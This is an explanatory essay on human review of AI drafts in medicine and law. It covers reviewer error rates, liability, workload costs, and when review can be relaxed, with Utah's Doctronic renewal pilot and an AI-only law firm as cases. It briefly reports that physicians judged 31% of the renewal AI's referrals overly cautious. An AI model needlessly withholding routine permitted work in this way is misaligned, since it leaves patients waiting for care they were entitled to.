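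The result probably overstates the benefit in practice. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. When a real model gives outdated advice, other models trained on similar material may give the same advice, and the physician would then see a green light. The trial also combined two measures, so its result cannot show whether the benchmark figure contributed anything.

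Planted errors can be part of routine work as well as research. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes putting known errors into an AI system's output to check whether its user catches them. Airport security screeners are tested this way, by software that adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of ordinary bags. A clinic could give each physician an occasional draft with a wrong dose, and block it from reaching the patient if the physician pressed "send". This would show the clinic how often its physicians catch errors, which it cannot learn from its approval records, and might keep them alert by making errors less rare.

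The estimate would be rough at first. If a physician catches 12 of 20 planted errors, their true rate could plausibly be from 39% to 78%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to 50% to 69%. The clinic would also have to plant omissions, because a test that used only misspelled drug names would overstate how well its reviewers catch errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a proposal, not a trial, so it does not show that planted errors improve review.

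Links to the source material make checking quicker, especially if they open the exact test result or contract clause behind a statement. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* recommends giving physicians this access. But a draft has no links for facts it leaves out, so reviewers can still miss those.

Better displays may also increase confidence more than accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a screen that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident but were not meaningfully more accurate, so measuring only speed and satisfaction would have given a misleadingly good result.

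A second reader can catch what the first missed, unless both make the same mistakes. If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors independently, together they catch 84%. But suppose half the errors are easy, and each reader has a 90% chance of catching them, while half are hard, and each reader has a 30% chance. Each reader still catches 60% on average, but the pair catches only 75%, because both tend to miss the hard ones. In the Swedish trial, two readers without AI still missed about a quarter of the cancers.

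The second reader must also expect to do a full check. A doctor interviewed for *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* described an assistant and a senior physician both reviewing findings to catch small errors. This works badly if each relaxes because the other is also checking. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Schwartz prepared the document and LoDuca signed it, but neither made sure that the cases it cited existed.

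The case for limiting reviewers' workload rests mostly on research on fatigue and time pressure, rather than on trials of a particular limit. A deployer can still set a sensible limit by timing careful reviews. In simulations that O'Kane and colleagues cite, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note, or about 13 notes an hour. A clinic that expects 30 such notes an hour from each physician should assume that physicians will skip part of the check. It should also avoid paying reviewers for each approval, since *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that nobody who benefits from an approval oversee it.

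### Liability for a wrong draft

In an American malpractice case, a patient must generally show that a clinician failed to provide the care expected of a reasonable professional and that this failure caused an injury. A clinician cannot use the fact that a model wrote the words as a defence. If a physician approves an instruction to take methotrexate daily for arthritis, a court would probably treat it much like one the physician had typed. A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence as well. The patient could also sue the software's maker, but would have to prove that the product was defective, and the maker could argue that the physician had the last chance to stop the error.

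The law is less clear when a physician and an AI system disagree. Sánchez explains that courts judge negligence partly by customary practice, and medicine has not yet settled on a custom for using AI. A physician may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) describes a specialist who sees what looks like a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the warning could lead to an unnecessary biopsy, while rejecting it requires a written justification and risks a lawsuit if the tool turns out to be right.

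Experiments with mock jurors suggest that this fear is reasonable. In 2021 Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. Participants judged the physician more favourably for accepting an AI system's advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. But they did not similarly favour a physician who rejected advice to give unusual care and gave standard care instead.

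In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors considered the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI system had detected the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. The pattern was similar for a missed lung cancer. Participants read short descriptions online and did not deliberate as a jury would, so the percentages do not predict verdicts. The results suggest that the law may reinforce automation bias, because a cautious radiologist has a personal reason to agree with every AI warning.

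Sánchez cites a September 2026 article in which Sokol reported that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and to give a better reason than that the system produced it. Such a record could protect a careful doctor in court, and writing it might also prompt a doctor who is rushing to reconsider the recommendation.

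### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Crootof, Kaminski and Price describe a similar idea, the "liability sponge". Toro-Tobon similarly argues that, in medicine, relying on a "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors.

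A physician who reviews drafts usually cannot choose the model, delay an update, reduce the number of messages or add a missing prescription to the screen. They can only read what the software shows them, look for more if there is time, and approve or reject the draft. If most physicians in an experiment miss a certain kind of error, a hospital that relies on a physician to catch it can expect failures, and punishing whoever was on duty does little to prevent more of them.

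The experiments could also weaken patients' claims in court. A physician might argue that missing an error two-thirds of their colleagues would also miss is not negligence, since the law expects only reasonable care. If the court agreed, the patient might receive no compensation unless the hospital or the AI's maker was liable for its own part in the failure.

People who favour making a single reviewer responsible reply that this makes the reviewer careful. Someone who knows that nobody else will answer for a mistake has a strong reason to find it, while several people who share the blame may each leave the checking to the others. A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) defends the traditional meaning of a physician's signature, that the physician has read and weighed the text. Laboratory studies cannot refute the claim that sole responsibility makes reviewers careful, because their participants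 do not risk being sued or losing a licence.

The argument is strongest when reviewers fail to look at all. Fear of liability can make a doctor open a file, and Cigna's doctors might have worked differently if each patient could easily have held them to account. But fear does not help a tired physician notice a symptom that the draft leaves out. It could even encourage unnecessary tests, although Sánchez stresses that nobody has yet shown this. The Medical Economics commentary itself places much of the blame on schedules based on the assumption that the AI is right and on productivity targets that count the saved minutes twice.

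Responsibility can be divided clearly if each party answers fully for what it controls. Suppose a clinic's model tells an arthritis patient to take her methotrexate every morning. If her weekly prescription was on the screen and the physician had time to read it, the physician should answer for approving the draft. If the clinic hid the prescription behind three menus and expected a decision every 20 seconds, most of the blame belongs to the clinic. If the AI provider knew that its latest update confused weekly and daily doses but did not warn its customers, a physician's signature should not excuse the provider.

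## What review costs and when it may be relaxed

A clinic that gives its physicians enough time to check each draft has to pay for that time, and its patients have to wait. The expense and delay are easy to justify when a draft could cause a methotrexate overdose, but harder to justify when the advice is routine and the patient has nobody else to ask.

### The measured workload

Hospitals introduced AI-drafted replies to patient messages to save clinicians time, but the evidence that they do is mixed. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found 35 studies of such drafts. In hospital pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they used. Measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

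*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used computer logs to follow 75 staff at a large New York City health system from October 2023 to August 2024. The staff used 19.4% of the drafts. They sent replies 6.76% faster but needed slightly more steps in the inbox to do so. The software also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that received no reply. Dismissing 8,000 unneeded drafts at ten seconds each would take clinicians about 22 hours. A filter that predicted which messages need a reply could save much of that time without leaving any advice unchecked.

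The Dartmouth team compared AI drafts with what clinicians wrote in more than 146,000 portal conversations. According to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026), the drafts were often too long, left out necessary questions or included irrelevant details. A new training method reduced the editing needed by 26%. The team measured how much the drafts differed from clinicians' replies, not how long editing took, so the study shows only that drafts could add work.

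Two studies reviewed by Hu and colleagues measured the time clinicians spent on messages when GPT-4 drafted replies. In a pilot with 162 clinicians, the time spent reading and writing messages did not change, but scores for workload and exhaustion fell significantly. In the other study, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, took just as long to reply and sent longer replies. Editing a draft may be less tiring than writing from scratch, which matters to exhausted physicians, but it does not free up time for more appointments.

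American billing rules may also discourage efficient review. Guo and colleagues describe codes that let clinicians charge for a portal exchange if it requires medical decision-making and more than five minutes of their time over seven days. A physician may therefore be unable to bill for carefully checking an AI draft in two minutes, even though spending six minutes writing the reply might have qualified.

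### What the hours buy

If reviewers spend two minutes on each of 10,000 drafts, reading them all takes 333 hours, or more than eight weeks of full-time work. Reading a 5% sample takes about 17 hours. At $150 an hour for a physician's time, full review costs $50,000 and sampling costs $2,500. Two minutes may be too little, since clinicians in simulations took 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note. At that pace, full review would take 750 hours.

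The value of review depends on how often the model is wrong. If 2% of 10,000 drafts contain a harmful error and reviewers catch 60% of those errors, they stop 120 in 333 hours of reading, or one every 2.8 hours. If a better model makes harmful errors in only 0.2% of drafts, reviewers stop 12 errors in the same 333 hours, at about $4,200 each. That is a reasonable price for preventing a fatal overdose but not for preventing a wasted trip to the clinic. A lower error rate therefore doesn't by itself justify dropping review, because the remaining errors may be fatal.

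### The case for relaxing review

Waiting for review can also harm patients, and this harm does not appear in the clinic's accounts. Someone who runs out of blood pressure tablets on Friday evening may go without them until a physician approves a renewal on Monday. If one patient in 100 gives up because of the wait, reviewing 10,000 renewals stops those 120 errors but leaves 100 people without medicine. The errors might still do more harm, but a clinic that counts only errors won't know about the patients who gave up.

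The problem is worse where professionals are scarce. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy estimates that shortages leave up to 500,000 of the state's residents without adequate mental health care. Requiring a clinician to check every answer may leave these people with no answer.

Review can also make good advice worse, as it sometimes did when physicians edited AMIE's diagnoses, and this matters more as models improve. If reviewers catch 60% of errors and 2% of a model's drafts contain one, review does more good than harm only if reviewers spoil fewer than about one in 80 sound drafts. At a 0.2% error rate, the limit falls to about one in 830. Reviewers of better models therefore need to be more careful or less ready to change drafts.

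### AI alone, clinicians alone and both together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Adding AI helped when the person was stronger, but adding a person tended to hurt when the AI was stronger. Most of the experiments predate today's language models and many had nothing to do with professional advice, but the pattern supports the worry that a reviewer weaker than the AI can make its advice worse.

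OpenAI found something similar when it built *HealthBench* (2025), a test of answers to health questions. Physicians' edits improved answers from the company's September 2024 models but not those from its April 2025 models. The scoring may have favoured the models, because it rewarded thoroughness and physicians do not usually write long chatbot answers.

Models have also beaten physicians on difficult written cases. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), a Microsoft study, reported that a system using OpenAI's o3 diagnosed about 80% of cases correctly, while physicians averaged 20%. The physicians could not use books, search engines or colleagues, and the cases were far harder than those in an ordinary clinic. The system could also request any fact in the case file and get a clear reply, which real patients cannot always give.

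A professional and an AI working together sometimes do better than either alone. Hu and colleagues describe a study in which 13 retina specialists answered common patient questions. Specialists working from GPT-4 drafts gave better answers overall than the specialists or any of five chatbots alone, and they reported saving time. The reviewers were experts in a narrow field, so they knew what to look for, and the models were older, so there was more to correct.

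The largest test in ordinary clinics took place at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians with and without an assistant based on GPT-4o across 39,849 visits. The assistant read the clinician's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. If it found a possible problem, it also gave an explanation, and the clinician decided what to do. Independent physicians rated a random sample of visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the assistant.

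The share of patients who reported feeling better afterwards did not differ significantly between the two groups. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and many common illnesses improve even after a mistake. OpenAI staff helped run the study. The benefit also depended on how Penda introduced the tool. Clinicians left many red warnings unresolved at first, but fewer after Penda began coaching them and tracking their responses.

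In the Penda study, the clinician examined the patient and the model checked the clinician's work, which reverses the usual order of review. This avoids some of the problems of approving a finished draft, since the clinician has to think about the case first. The study is strong evidence for giving clinicians an AI assistant, but it cannot support removing the clinician, because it had no group of patients treated by the AI alone.

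### When lay people use the model alone

Relaxing review helps people without a professional only if the unreviewed advice is better than whatever they would otherwise use. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,298 British adults. Participants read medical scenarios written by doctors, named conditions that could explain the symptoms and chose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all released in 2024. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

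Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Some participants left out important symptoms, and others did not recognise a correct suggestion among several wrong ones.

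The trial is a serious objection to relaxing review on the basis of a model's high scores on written cases. It does not show that a physician's review would have fixed the problem, since a physician reading the draft would also not know about the symptoms the user left out. Newer models are better at asking questions, and a system such as AMIE interviews the patient instead of waiting for a complete account. These changes may close much of the gap, but a deployer can find out only by testing its service with the people who will use it.

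Drafts from older models could also be dangerous if no one reviewed them. In an oncology study that Hu and colleagues describe, physicians judged that about 7% of GPT-4's replies to 100 invented patient messages posed a risk of severe harm or death. Current models should do better, but even a tenth of that rate would mean about 70 such replies in 10,000.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing whether AI can renew prescriptions without a physician checking each one first. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. Doctronic, a health technology company, began offering the service to patients in January 2026.

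A patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or prescription label. The software checks a national prescription network for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and whether the drug is working. If everything fits the guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI system. Medical Economics (2026) reported that patients pay $4 per renewal and can get a free video visit if the AI does not approve the renewal.

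The software may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, counted 192 drugs the software may renew, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Most are routine, but the list includes apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding. A patient who stops taking it can have a stroke, so wrongly renewing or wrongly refusing it can do lasting harm.

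The agreement relaxes review in three phases. Originally, physicians had to check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached a pharmacy. They would then check every decision for the next 1,000 patients after the fact, and finally 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a later change, under which each group of medicines needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can leave the first phase. The office must also approve the move. It has removed butalbital and flecainide from the list.

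Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported results from the first five months, when physicians were still checking every renewal. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. Physicians considered 31% of the AI's referrals overly cautious.

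These results are encouraging, but they come from a small number of cases reviewed by Doctronic's own physicians. The 97% figure is on the high side because a renewal needed approval from only one of two people. Physicians also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they could have agreed with an unsafe renewal because the AI never asked about the problem. According to slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, and an independent evaluation has begun.

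About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Doctronic had given the office its analyses of cases in which the AI and the supervising clinicians disagreed, and had rated none of these cases above minor-to-moderate risk. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the service benefited patients.

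If the same proportions held in the final phase, physicians would still see about a third of all requests. Of 10,000 requests, the AI would refer 2,800 and renew 7,200, and physicians would review a sample of 360 to 720 renewals. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That would further reduce physicians' work, but the extra approvals would be cases the AI now refers to physicians as too doubtful to renew, so its record on easier cases would be weak evidence of how well it would handle these.

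### Objections to the Utah pilot

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot to be suspended immediately and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. It argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because a patient may need a different dose or have developed a side effect, and that people who renew without reassessment can stay on unsuitable drugs for years. Public Citizen (2026) supported the call, and the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

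The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that medical professionals had vetted the plan and that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, but it did not address the board's objection to the later phases, in which most renewals would go through without anyone checking them first. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

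Doctronic said in its proposal to the state that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. If so, software that asks every patient about side effects may be safer than current practice, even if it is worse than the reassessment the board describes. A fair trial would compare the AI with the way clinicians renew prescriptions now.

Responsibility is less clear. The office tells the public that every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, that companies must have malpractice insurance or insure themselves, and that patients keep their right to sue. But under the Doctronic agreement, the licensing division will not act against a physician merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal if the physician had no direct contact with the patient. A physician can therefore be the named prescriber on thousands of renewals with little risk to their licence,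 which removes one of the traditional reasons for requiring a professional's signature.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* also reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny the tool first received. In the same article, Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that AI systems doing clinicians' work need a licensing framework with common standards.

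The agreement's first term ran until October 2026, and any continuation required a new decision by the office.

### Garfield.Law

In May 2025, England's Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, its first law firm to provide services purely through AI. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, a client uploads an unpaid invoice, and the software checks whether the claim is within the legal time limit and whether the debtor is solvent. It can then draft letters, start a claim and prepare documents for trial.

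The SRA required several safeguards. The software may not propose case law, which prevents the kind of mistake Steven Schwartz made. The client must approve each step before the software takes it, and named solicitors are responsible for everything the software produces. The client's approval is a useful check on facts such as the amount owed, but a plumber chasing an invoice cannot be expected to notice a mistake in court procedure.

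Philip Young, the firm's founder, therefore planned to check every document himself at first. He told the Law Gazette he was doing so, and the newspaper noted that this would not be viable if the service took off. He expected to move later to a "risk-based sampling approach", which, according to Law360, would concentrate on higher-risk work.

The reason is the firm's prices. It charged £7.50 for a formal letter demanding payment. If a solicitor's time costs £200 an hour, the whole fee pays for two and a quarter minutes of checking. The £2 charge for a polite reminder pays for 36 seconds. Requiring a solicitor to study every letter would raise the price or end the service. Many small businesses would then write off unpaid debts, as Young's brother-in-law, a plumber, used to do.

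Sampling is easier to defend here than in medicine because a wrong demand for £300 can usually be withdrawn, and the debtor can dispute it before a judge decides the claim. But if the deadline for a claim is missed, the client may lose the money permanently, so a solicitor should keep checking cases with that risk first. Neither the SRA's announcement nor Young's published plans gave an error rate that the firm had to achieve before moving to sampling. Without one, the firm could relax review because it had become busy, even if the software had not proved reliable.

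### What a clean run proves

Suppose physicians check 250 renewals and find no harmful errors. The true error rate, p, could still be above zero, because rare errors will often not appear in 250 cases. The chance of no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance at 5% gives an upper bound on p of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 1.2% for 250 cases. A quick approximation is 3 divided by n.

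If reviewers find no harmful errors in 250 renewals, the next 10,000 could still contain up to about 120, a rate of 1.2%. This upper bound assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only 60%, the bound rises to 2.0%. If they catch 35%, the highest detection rate for any planted error in the patient-portal simulation, it rises to 3.4%.

| Clean cases | Upper bound if reviewers catch every error | Upper bound if they catch 60% |
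|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.40% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.17% |

These bounds apply only if later cases resemble the ones physicians checked. Utah's original plan would have spread 250 patients over about 190 drugs, so many drugs might have appeared once or not at all. Requiring 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines is a clear improvement, but a group could still include very few prescriptions for a rarely used drug. If only five of the 250 were for that drug, finding no errors in those five would be compatible with an error rate of up to 45%.

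Physicians will disagree with the AI at least occasionally in most trials, so regulators also need to decide how many disagreements to accept. The part of Doctronic's agreement that describes the phases lists how often physicians agree with the AI as a measure but sets no pass mark. Utah's agreement with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines, requires physicians and the AI to agree in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's early results would have missed the 98% mark, even on the generous 97% measure.

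A pass mark of 98% allows four disagreements in 250 cases, but the true disagreement rate could still be about 3.6%. Many disagreements are harmless. For example, a reviewer may request a blood test simply out of caution. But a single disagreement could be a fatal error, so a regulator should examine each one as well as count them.

### Conditions for relaxing review

The task must be narrow enough for past cases to predict future ones. Renewing an unchanged prescription for a stable patient meets this condition better than answering any question a patient might ask, and drafting a debt letter meets it better than advising on a whole dispute. A new drug, a change to the model or a lower threshold for approval creates a partly new task, and the deployer should go back to checking the new part in full.

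The deployer must also know the error rate, not just how often reviewers agree with the AI. Some reviewers should judge cases before they see the AI's recommendation, and some should contact the patient to find facts that the AI missed. Planted errors would show how many mistakes the reviewers catch. Someone outside the company should verify the results. The regulator should set the pass mark before the trial begins, because a company that has already built its business around sampling will be tempted to accept whatever error rate it achieves.

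Review may be relaxed only if the harm from a missed error is small or can still be reversed when the error is found. Utah's office applies a similar rule when it chooses what to test, and demands more evidence when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. Anthropic's waiver for fully paid insurance claims follows the same reasoning. Deployers can also make harm easier to reverse. If physicians check renewals the next day, the pharmacy may not have handed over the tablets yet, and a 30-day supply exposes the patient to less risk than a 90-day supply.

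People whose cases the software cannot handle must be able to reach a professional quickly. The software at Legion has to stop and refer patients who mention suicide, pregnancy, signs of mania or severe side effects. But a patient referred to a clinician with no free appointments still has to wait, so a deployer that saves 300 hours of review should spend some of them on these cases.

Finally, someone must have the authority and the staff to restore full checking. Utah's office has the legal power to stop a failing service, because it can end an agreement at any time. But a clinic that has cut its reviewing from 333 hours to 17 cannot restore the other 316 overnight if an update makes its software confuse weekly and daily doses. The software should then hold the affected drafts until enough physicians are available to read them, even if patients have to wait.
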